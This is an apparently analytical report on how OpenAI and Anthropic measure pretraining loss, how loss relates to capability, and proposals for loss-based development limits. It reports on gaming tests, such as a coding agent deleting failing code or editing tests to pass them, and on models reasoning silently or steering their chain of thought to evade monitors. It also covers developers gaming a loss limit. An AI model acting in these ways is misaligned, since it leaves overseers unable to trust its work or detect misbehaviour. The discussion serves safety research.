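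*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, describes how to measure improvements in training methods. The figures in its example are made up, but OpenAI could follow the procedure. Suppose a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. From the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, it calculates that those methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model. The 2026 methods are then about 3.3 times as efficient.

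Some methods help much more in large runs than in small ones, so part of this gain may exist only because the company also tripled its computation. To check, the company trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods, using only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the gain at the old scale is 2.5 times. If OpenAI's gain were much larger at the new scale than at the old one, that would support gw's account, in which years of research improved results once the company could apply it in full-size runs. Davidson guesses that AI companies already measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and asks them to publish the data.

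A few further tests on other text would narrow things down.

| Main cause of the fall | Loss against training computation | Loss on other text |
|---|---|---|
| Larger runs | On the old line | Also falls faster on prose |
| Better general methods or data | Below the old line | Also falls faster on prose |
| More code in training | Below the old line | Falls faster on all code, much less on prose |
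| Leaked test code | Below the old line | Little change on newly written code |
| Model-written test code | Below the old line | Little change on code from before 2022 |

OpenAI could run most of these tests with little compute because it already has the models. Separating the effect of new data from that of new methods would take more compute, since OpenAI would have to train a model on new data with an old recipe, as Patel and Han did, but at a scale closer to that of its products.

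None of these measurements distinguishes AI-assisted research from other research, because a better training method lowers the loss by the same amount whether a person or an agent thought of it. To distinguish them, OpenAI would have to go through the changes it made to pretraining since 2025 and record who proposed each one, who ran the experiments and how long the work would have taken without AI.

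## What models could do at each level of loss

Pachocki thinks the loss is worth tracking, whatever made it fall faster in 2026, because OpenAI's models gained new abilities as it fell. There is good evidence that models with lower loss are generally more capable, but much weaker evidence that a particular ability appears at a particular loss.

### The levels and the abilities

Pachocki pairs four levels of log-perplexity with what OpenAI's models could do at each one. *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, gives the values as approximate.

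| Log-perplexity | Model at about that level | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | GPT-6 generation | Major ability in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | GPT-6.2 Astra | A run of solved open problems in mathematics |

OpenAI made all four pairings after training the models, by seeing what they could do and matching those abilities to the loss values. This method would produce an orderly list even if loss had little to do with ability, because anything else that changed steadily over the same years, such as OpenAI's computing budget, would also line up with the abilities.

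The years when the loss barely changed are a better test of how well it predicts a model's abilities, and it predicts them poorly in those years. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems on that year's AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, and that o1 solved 74%, although the two models have the same loss. The base model may limit what post-training can achieve, but the finished model's abilities can't be predicted from the loss alone.

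### The Slack thread and the October results

The most specific account is for a loss of about 0.76. According to Huxiu, OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and when the loss reached that level, solutions began to appear one after another in a Slack thread. Pachocki describes this as almost surreal for people who used to do mathematics.

This pairing is better evidence than the other three because OpenAI had already spent a year trying similar questions on models above and below this level of loss. It would be better still if every model had received the same problems and the same amount of computation, but Huxiu doesn't report whether they did, or name the model or the problems.

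The most likely candidates are the results OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that an unreleased internal model produced 372 results that resolved open problems or made substantial progress on them, nearly all from a single agent given a single prompt. The timing fits, because Huxiu dates the Astra class of models to September. But OpenAI may also have had the 0.732 model by then, and if that model produced the results, they belong at a lower level of loss than the one Pachocki gives.

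*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies about 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as settling special cases. The results cover 90 of the 500 problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics, and at least three results are at the level of a Fields Medal, the field's best-known prize. Of all the results, 42% come with complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

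Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' responses and identifies a few of the problems. Tim Santens had considered one result, "Quasi-Riemann", complete science fiction. (The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.) Roman Sauer recognized a favorite trick, replacing a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, in the solutions to problems 207 and 335. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun and was stunned to see it work on two such different problems.

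Huxiu reports that in November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. Anthropic measures loss on different text and in different units, so the 0.76 figure doesn't apply to its models. The two companies produced this kind of mathematics within weeks of each other, which suggests that OpenAI's result wasn't peculiar to one model.

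### Why solutions can arrive all at once

A model can improve gradually and still suddenly start solving problems. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps, the model can't go back to fix a mistake, and each step succeeds independently with the same probability.

| Chance that one step is right | Chance of finishing 10 steps | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 82% | 13% |
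| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

The model in the third row is only four percentage points more likely than the one in the top row to get any one step right, but it solves more than a third of the long proofs, while the top-row model solves almost none. Real models do check their work, and nobody has published a formula for calculating how reliable each step is from log-perplexity. But if a small drop in loss makes each step slightly more reliable, performance will improve much more on long tasks than on short ones.

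Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results cover about 9% of them, and full solutions about 6%. Open problems vary widely in difficulty, and an improving model will reach the easiest few percent first. A few percent of 4,000 is still over a hundred problems. More than 90% of the problems remained out of reach, so the model had probably only begun to work through the list.

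The success rate also depends on things other than the base model. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, which Leech and colleagues say it reached using swarms of 10,000 agents. The October results each took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Easier problems and more computation may each explain some of the difference in rates.

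### Yudkowsky's objection and the forecast for 0.68 to 0.70

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than two decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, responded to the chart in a post quoted by thezvi. He objected that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities models would have at each point on the vertical axis.

This seems right about the abilities on Pachocki's list. The closest thing to a counterexample is OpenAI's mostly accurate forecast of GPT-4's success on short Python problems. But OpenAI was forecasting the score on an existing test that its smaller models could already partly pass. To predict in 2023 that models would solve famous open problems at a loss of 0.76, someone would have had to know how loss affects an ability that no model had yet shown.

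Pachocki makes one prediction, which Davidmanheim (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as log-perplexity enters the range from about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

Supporters of this forecast concede most of Yudkowsky's point, since they predict that something will happen without saying what. They also give no standard for what counts as transformative. They could count it as a success if a model at 0.69 designs a useful drug, and probably also if it only solves more of the 4,000 problems. It's hard to imagine a failure that would show the forecast was wrong.

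It also isn't clear where the range comes from. The gaps between the four earlier levels are roughly 0.08, 0.11 and 0.04, and subtracting their average from 0.76 gives 0.68, though that may be a coincidence. Even if the range was calculated this way, three uneven gaps between abilities chosen after the fact are a poor basis for predicting a fourth.

The test may come soon. At the pace that Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI would enter the range in early February 2027 and leave it by late March. But post-training will improve in the meantime, so an ability that first appears at 0.70 might also have been possible at 0.73 with the newer methods.

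Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that post-training alone could turn present base models into a superhuman AI researcher, with no further drop in loss. They wrote *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Not knowing which abilities appear at which level of loss doesn't trouble them much, because they want to slow AI development now regardless. Yudkowsky's objection is much more serious for someone who wants to stop just before a dangerous ability appears.

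OpenAI could replace the vague forecast with a precise one. It has models with losses of about 0.76 and 0.732, and a large set of open problems that it has already posed to one model. It could run both models on the problems with a fixed amount of computation, publish the share each solves, and register a prediction for a loss of 0.70 before training a model that reaches it. A single accurate prediction would not prove much, but it would be the first of its kind.

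### How well loss predicts test scores

Most research on the link between loss and ability uses benchmarks, because they provide enough scores for a statistical comparison. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data. They saved copies during training and tested them on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

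On some tests, including broad exams and school mathematics problems, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. Du and colleagues found these thresholds even with smoother scores that gave partial credit, although critics had argued that such thresholds come from all-or-nothing scoring, as in the table of proof steps above. These results are the best early evidence for levels like Pachocki's, though Du and colleagues located the thresholds after training the models, and every current model has the abilities they tested.

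Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared about 30 public base models from different developers. They measured how many bits each model needed per character of text, which removes the effect of the tokenizer. They used web pages to test compression for knowledge and common sense, program code for coding, and mathematical papers for mathematics. In each area, the average benchmark score rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95.

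These models had little or none of the reasoning training that now accounts for much of a product's ability. A straight-line trend across the models available in 2024 also may not continue, because a benchmark score can't go above 100% and a long proof can stay out of reach for years before a model can produce it.

Later research suggests that loss is less reliable for individual tasks. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published data on how performance changes with scale, and found a simple, predictable trend on only 39% of tasks. On the rest, scores jumped, stayed flat, fluctuated or got worse. Huang and colleagues averaged several benchmarks in each area, which smooths out such irregularities. Together, the two results suggest that loss tracks the average of many abilities well but is a poor guide to when a given ability will appear, which is what Pachocki's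 list is about.

For reasoning models, Ivanov provides the most recent figures. The 19 open-weight models in the sample came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula of the form

capability index = a − b × (base-model loss) + 6.9 × (release date in years)

to their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.9 means that a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher at the same loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open reasoning models overall. Loss and date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

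This is impressively accurate, but the wide range of sizes makes it easier, because even a crude measure can distinguish an 8-billion-parameter model from one with a trillion. The remaining 10% of the variation corresponds to errors about a third as large as the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation were 10 points, the typical error would be about three points, or nearly three months of progress for the best open models. So the formula could reliably rank a strong model above a weak one but might easily put two rival flagships in the wrong order.

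The date term may also understate the capability gain when a company first adopts reasoning training, since all 19 models already had it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, which have almost the same loss and came out 11 months apart.

### One company's code as a measure of general ability

OpenAI's chart measures loss only on OpenAI's code, so the argument needs another step. The reasoning a model needs to predict code well is also useful elsewhere, perhaps most of all in mathematics, since a proof in Lean is a kind of program.

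In a post that Ivanov links to, Toby Ord worries that loss on code exaggerates recent models' general progress, because developers have trained them with more emphasis on code. Ivanov thinks this doesn't matter much, because the results for code and web text agreed well. But each of those results combined three datasets, and OpenAI's sample is more like one of the individual datasets, which agreed less well.

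Huang and colleagues matched the text to the skill, which is another reason for caution. Their result supports using loss on code to predict coding ability, but it is weaker evidence on whether loss on code predicts skill in law, biology or persuasion. Lourie and colleagues found that changing the text used to measure loss could change which training data looked better.

The levels also can't be applied to other companies' models without adjustment. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word, so a direct comparison would place Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the tokenizer was easy.

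Finally, loss might stop tracking ability once companies have a reason to manipulate it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, commented under Davidmanheim's post that a developer could surely raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thought loss was harder to game than most alternatives. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch crude tricks, partly by giving the model extra training to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They are less sure about changes with an innocent explanation, such as a new training objective or an unusual tokenizer.

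### Reasoning that models do not write down

Models' ability to work through a problem without writing out the steps does seem to improve fairly steadily as loss falls, and it makes them harder to supervise.

Developers use other AI systems to read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that this can be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and final answers. Suppose a coding agent makes a test pass by deleting the part of the program that fails. The edited file may look like ordinary tidying, but the model may have written in its chain of thought that it couldn't fix the bug and would delete the failing code instead.

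Monitoring a model's written reasoning works best when the model has to write that reasoning to solve the problem. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so in a long calculation it needs to write down intermediate results and read them back. If it can do the whole calculation internally, the text may contain nothing for a monitor to find.

On 10 November 2026, Pachocki and fourteen co-authors reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* how several stages of development affect monitorability. They studied two proxies for how easy a model is to monitor: its ability to solve problems without a chain of thought, and its "controllability", or how well it can control what it writes in its chain of thought. A model with high controllability could, in principle, keep suspicious thoughts out of the text.

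Lower base-model perplexity improved reasoning without a chain of thought, as did some changes to model architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. The researchers call both proxies imperfect. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and one that can censor its chain of thought may not do so. But they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. Huxiu reports that OpenAI had already seen some decline in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra.

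Pretraining plausibly has this effect because the model can't write out intermediate steps before predicting a token. Suppose a file contains the line `assert total([3, 5, 9]) ==` and the next token is 17. The programmer had already done the addition, so the file doesn't show the working. To predict 17, the model has to find the definition of `total` and apply it to the list within the computation for a single token. Lowering the loss on millions of such lines means getting better at this.

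draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence from several sources that lower perplexity consistently improves unwritten reasoning in the finished models. The post also cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its data through some of the same layers several times before producing a token. This gives the model more computation per token and so more room for unwritten reasoning. It also complicates the comparison, because Astra would then differ from earlier models in both its loss and its architecture. A cleaner test would compare models with the same architecture and different losses.

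These findings matter for OpenAI because it calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, its arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. They also make part of Pachocki's forecast easier to test. As the loss approaches 0.68 to 0.70, Pachocki expects unnamed abilities and "further degradation" in the main current methods of auditing models, and links to the November study. OpenAI can check the predicted degradation by measuring how long a task each new model can complete without a chain of thought.

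According to draganover, OpenAI has already published the relationship between loss and time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete) for its existing models. The post asks every leading company to do the same, which would show whether the pattern holds for models trained on other data.

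## Anthropic's loss curve and reply, 4 December 2026

Anthropic published its own loss figures twelve days after OpenAI did, and about a month after it had redacted most of the key evidence from METR's report. Kaplan called Pachocki's article "a valuable contribution" and responded with a loss curve that starts at Claude 1. He spends much of the post arguing that loss is an excellent research tool but, by itself, a poor basis for limits on AI development.

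### The curve

机器之心 gives the values below, along with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. (Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the informal name for the October 2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fable is larger than Opus, which is larger than Sonnet.)

| Model | Date | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
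| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
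| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

(机器之心 puts Fable 5.2 in September, but Anthropic released it on 9 November.)

Anthropic had not released any of the three internal models when it published the chart. The one with the lowest loss is the strongest model the company uses internally. It scores 6.9 points above Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's index, a bigger step than the 4.7 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Ivanov cites a long-run trend of 16.6 points a year for the best models on Epoch's index. If Anthropic's index uses about the same scale, 6.9 points is five months of progress at that rate.

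The next large drop may be delayed. On 30 November, according to 机器之心, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put the effort into alignment research and securing model weights.

### Shape and timing

机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as turning sharply downward in 2026. Its numbers show a milder change, at least for the products.

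| Models compared | Period | Fall in loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2023 to February 2025 | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview | February 2025 to April 2026 | 0.029 | 0.025 |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 | April to November 2026 | 0.013 | 0.022 |
| First to last internal model | August to November 2026 | 0.013 | 0.052 |

The loss of Anthropic's released models fell only about 30% faster in 2026 than in the company's first two years. OpenAI's fell about seven times faster after February 2026 than before, in the fit by Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham. Anthropic's curve is flat only across the three Sonnets, which probably share a base model.

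This suggests that OpenAI's sudden break came from something specific to OpenAI rather than from AI agents, which both companies use. It therefore supports gw's explanation that OpenAI was catching up on pretraining. But the loss of Anthropic's internal models fell two or three times as fast as that of its products had, so Anthropic may also have begun to speed up in the second half of 2026. Three models in three months are only weak evidence of this.

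Progress can also be accelerating when the loss curve is a straight line, because each further drop is harder to achieve near the loss floor. With an invented floor of 0.15, the part of Anthropic's loss above the floor shrank by about 12% a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 24% a year between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2. A lower floor would bring the two rates closer together.

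OpenAI's loss fell by 17% from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's fell by 24% from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2. The first model in each pair came out in March 2023 and the second in November 2026. By February 2025, Anthropic had made 45% of its total drop. OpenAI had made 24% of its total drop counting GPT-4.5, or 6% counting only the cheaper GPT-4o.

### Why the heights cannot be compared

Those percentages don't show that Anthropic improved more. GPT-4 was a stronger model than Claude 1, so Anthropic started further behind. Each company also measures loss on its own code, according to oaoage, and one company's code may contain more boilerplate or more idiosyncratic choices that no model can predict.

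The numbers are even less comparable, because their units may differ. This table converts Anthropic's values to nats per token under three assumptions about what the values measure, at four bytes per token.

| If Anthropic's figures are in | Claude 1 | Fable 5.2 | November internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nats per token | 0.313 | 0.237 | 0.225 |
| Bits per byte | 0.868 | 0.657 | 0.624 |
| Nats per byte | 1.252 | 0.948 | 0.900 |

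OpenAI's values for its models from the same months are 0.913, 0.761 and 0.732. Anthropic's models would look far better than OpenAI's under the first assumption, somewhat better under the second and much worse under the third. The first assumption is hard to believe, since it would mean Claude 1 predicted code several times better than GPT-4 did.

oaoage's summary of Kaplan is that only the slopes can be compared. Strictly, even this is too generous, because a slope has units too. Anthropic's 0.022 a year and OpenAI's 0.156 a year don't show which company was improving faster. What can be compared is how much each curve changed relative to its own past.

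### What loss misses

Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. 机器之心 gives Anthropic's scores for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's own index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* includes Epoch's scores for the same models.

| Model | Log-perplexity (OpenAI) | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
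| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

Epoch fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 on Anthropic's index are slightly more than that 20-point gap, but OpenAI's loss barely changed from GPT-4o to o3. A loss limit of 0.89, for example, would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Epoch's uncertainty intervals for the two don't overlap (131 to 139 for GPT-4.5 and 144 to 149 for o3), so o3's higher capability ranking doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks.

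The three Sonnets show the same thing less clearly. Epoch's interval for Claude 3.6 Sonnet runs from 129 to 139, so the improvement on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be noise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is clearly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch tested it with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer. Among other things, the loss doesn't measure the computation such models use while answering, which they learned to use well through reinforcement learning.

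The largest mismatch between loss and ability came in 2024. Epoch estimates that the best score of any developer began rising 90% faster in April of that year, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. OpenAI previewed o1 only in September, so either Epoch's date is a few months early or something else had already begun to raise scores. nostalgebraist found that the rate of increase in OpenAI's own scores similarly doubled. On Epoch's figures, OpenAI gained 2.5 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and 18.4 points in the next 11 months, up to o3. Its log-perplexity fell by 0.009 in the first period and 0.002 in the second.

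From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, log-perplexity fell by 0.073 and the score rose by about 7 points. At that rate, o3 would have needed a log-perplexity of about 0.70 to reach its score through pretraining alone, lower than any value OpenAI has published. The early scores are very uncertain, so this only roughly indicates how much post-training contributed.

Loss predicts capability better when models have had similar post-training. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had o1's training in long reasoning, and the one with the lower loss scores about 10 points higher. Across the seven Claude models of 2026 for which 机器之心 gives both loss and capability score, the correlation between the two is −0.95. Loss and scores both improved over the same six months, so this doesn't show that one caused the other. One exception is the August internal model, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points less, perhaps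 because Anthropic had not finished post-training it.

So the objection is strongest when a company makes large changes to its reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did in 2024. A limit on loss would give every company a reason to make such changes.

Pachocki had already acknowledged this weakness and proposed combining perplexity with other measurements. OpenAI employees had stressed that this was not yet a specific proposal. Kaplan's objection therefore applies to a limit on loss alone, which OpenAI didn't propose, but it does show that a combined limit would depend heavily on the unspecified "other measurements".

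Elvis Saravia, a co-founder of the AI education company DAIR.AI, made the same criticism while welcoming the release. 机器之心 reports that Saravia found the curves much more useful than vague claims about benchmarks that companies can game.

### Making the number look worse

A developer can also comply with a limit on loss by making the reported figure worse without making the finished model worse. 机器之心 lists several of Kaplan's examples, the simplest of which involves the learning rate. Lowering that rate toward the end of pretraining reduces the loss. If companies were not allowed to go below 0.75, a developer could declare pretraining finished at 0.77, with the learning rate still high, and lower the rate during the next stage of training. The loss would then drop to 0.74, and the product would be the same as if there had been no limit.

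A company could also train the model toward a goal besides predicting the next token, or use a method such as text diffusion, for which the usual loss is not the natural measure. Or it could leave a mismatch between the format of the test files and that of its training data. It could do any of these without intending to cheat, since it might have good engineering reasons for each and no longer have a reason to avoid them.

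According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan thinks a company would lose almost nothing by evading the limit this way, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. To lower its capability score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors could catch the lie more easily.

This contrast is probably overstated, because capability scores depend a lot on how the tester runs the model. Anthropic's chart, for example, gives GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4, but Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the one available to the public. A developer could honestly report a lower score by allowing fewer reasoning tokens or simpler tools, and reserve the better setup for its own staff. Still, an auditor could rerun the test with more generous settings. Undoing an odd pretraining recipe takes much more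 work, and Larsen and colleagues worried that in some cases nobody could tell whether the recipe was a trick.

### Pushing effort into reinforcement learning

Kaplan expects that if companies could no longer lower the loss, they would use smaller, cheaper base models and apply much more reinforcement learning. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. Kaplan considers this shift more dangerous than better pretraining.

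Much of the danger comes from the tasks on which companies train their models. A reinforcement learning environment is a task that is scored automatically. If it rewards a coding model when all the tests pass, and the model can edit the tests, training will reinforce editing the tests. Anthropic has thousands of such environments, and a small flaw in one can matter a lot after enough training. 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents in which its models misbehaved.

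Kaplan also gives some new evidence that models built on better base models are better behaved. Anthropic ran an automated audit on four models post-trained at about the same time, and scored how often and how badly they misbehaved, with lower scores being better. 机器之心 gives 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan thinks stronger base models generalize better from alignment training, and reports that several generations of Claude fit this pattern.

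Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness that it was in a test, which may partly explain its good behavior. Kaplan admits that the evidence is preliminary. It also doesn't quite match the question, because the audit compared larger and smaller base models after similar post-training, while a limit on loss would lead to a small base model with far more reinforcement learning than usual. To see whether such a model behaves worse, Anthropic could train a smaller model until it matched Opus 5.5's capability score, then run the same audit on both.

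However, OpenAI found that base models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan accepts this, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked to. He answers that the models that monitor for misbehavior will also improve as pretraining does. Better monitors help when the evidence is in the model's text or actions, but they help much less if the model has worked out a plan without writing any of it down.

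Another difficulty Lorica picks out in Kaplan's post is that companies could use the time under a limit to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues had discussed this two days earlier. A company barred from lowering its loss still has reason to look for better methods, and will accumulate unused ones. Other developers could steal them, or the company could apply them all at once when the limit ended and return close to the original trend. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well as large pretraining runs. They still favor the simpler limit if nothing better is available, because a delay is harmful only if the faster progress afterward does more damage than the extra time was worth.

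Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add measures of overall capability after training, of models' ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Four days earlier, thezvi had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests to perplexity without naming a specific test. In his reply, Kaplan names the Epoch Capabilities Index for overall capability. For the other two, he says what to measure but gives no agreed way to measure it.

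### The computation behind the models

On the same day, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases much less. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a later clarification noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

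An upper limit on computation puts a lower limit on how much of the improvement in loss came from better methods and data. Suppose Opus 5.5 was one of the models below 10^26 operations and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 3 × 10^25. With a loss floor of 0.15 and an exponent of 0.1, the fall in loss from 0.279 to 0.243 is equivalent to about 26 times as much computation. Apart from the two losses, all these figures are assumptions. Actual computation could have grown by a factor of at most 3.3, so better methods and data would account for at least a factor of eight.

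Outsiders can't yet do this calculation properly because Anthropic didn't say which models were below the threshold. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" means the largest ones could be above it. Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably are, and perhaps Opus 5.5 too, but that several earlier Opus models are not. If so, there would be no known limit on computation for the lower end of Anthropic's curve, which is the most interesting part.

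According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has been so rapid that loss is now a much better guide to a model's ability than training computation. A developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single run, though it would still need a great deal of computing power for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

This matters for regulation because New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both use a threshold of 10^26 operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June. Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure had a competitive downside.

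backslashN worries that international agreements to slow AI development would be harder to enforce, because most of them rely on finding and monitoring very large computing clusters. Nesov is less pessimistic. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the methods available now are three times as efficient, a model of that level would still take 10^26, and one like Fable 5.2 would take more. These are guesses, but they show why a regulator would want the computation and the loss for each model. Anthropic has published the loss of each, but it has given only one loose limit on computation for most of a year's releases.

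### What a fair comparison would need

Both companies say they want shared measures. Kaplan is eager to collaborate on them, and oaoage reports that Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI. The companies could begin by exchanging test sets. If OpenAI's models had the lower loss on both companies' code, the result would be hard to dispute. If each company's models did better on its own code, that would show how much a familiar style helps. But each company would have to show the other some of its private code, and neither is likely to want to.

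A neutral text would avoid this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble one fairly easily. It should contain both prose and code, none of it published before the newest model finished training. But much of what people publish now is partly written by AI, and a sample full of Claude's prose would favor Claude. The tester could commission some of the text or take it from organizations that can vouch for how they wrote it.

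The tester would then convert each model's total penalty to bits per byte, to reduce the effect of different tokenizers. The models would also have to get the same amount of preceding text, and a company could not choose the most flattering point in training. This last condition is hard to meet. Nesov thinks that both companies probably continue pretraining old base models, so a product line may have several base models at different stages, some with the learning rate lowered and some without. The simplest rule would be to test the exact base model from which the company made its product, and to record where it was in the learning rate schedule.

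Somebody independent would have to run the test, because the companies won't hand over their base models and could train on the text if they received it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has committed to embedded evaluators as well. An evaluator could bring the text into each company, run it on a machine that keeps no record of it, and leave with only the totals.

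The text would still need replacing from time to time, since some of it might leak. To keep the curve continuous, the evaluator would run a few models on both the old and new text. If those models averaged 0.30 bits per byte on the old text and 0.33 on the new, for example, the difference would come from the text, and the evaluator could adjust for it.

Ivanov's study of 19 open models already meets most of these conditions, and it needed no cooperation from the developers.

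### Other developers

Google had not joined OpenAI and Anthropic in publishing a loss curve by 5 December, when 机器之心 noted calls for it to do so. Coverage of the exchange mentions no similar curve from Meta or xAI. Both have been more open in the past. Meta plotted the training loss of its first Llama models in 2023, and xAI released the base model of Grok-1 in 2024.

Chinese developers have published more, though not a history of their own models on one private text. Moonshot AI published a loss curve for Kimi K2, and DeepSeek compared its V3 model with other companies' models in a December 2024 report. DeepSeek tested four base models on part of the Pile, a public collection of text, and reported bits per byte so that the different tokenizers would not distort the result. V3 scored 0.548, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 0.542 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B 0.638. But the Pile had been public since 2020,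 so any of the models could have trained on text from the test.

Ivanov's code is public, so other researchers can extend the comparison to new Chinese models as their developers release the base weights. Some of these models will need a larger computer than the one Ivanov used. He had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it didn't fit.
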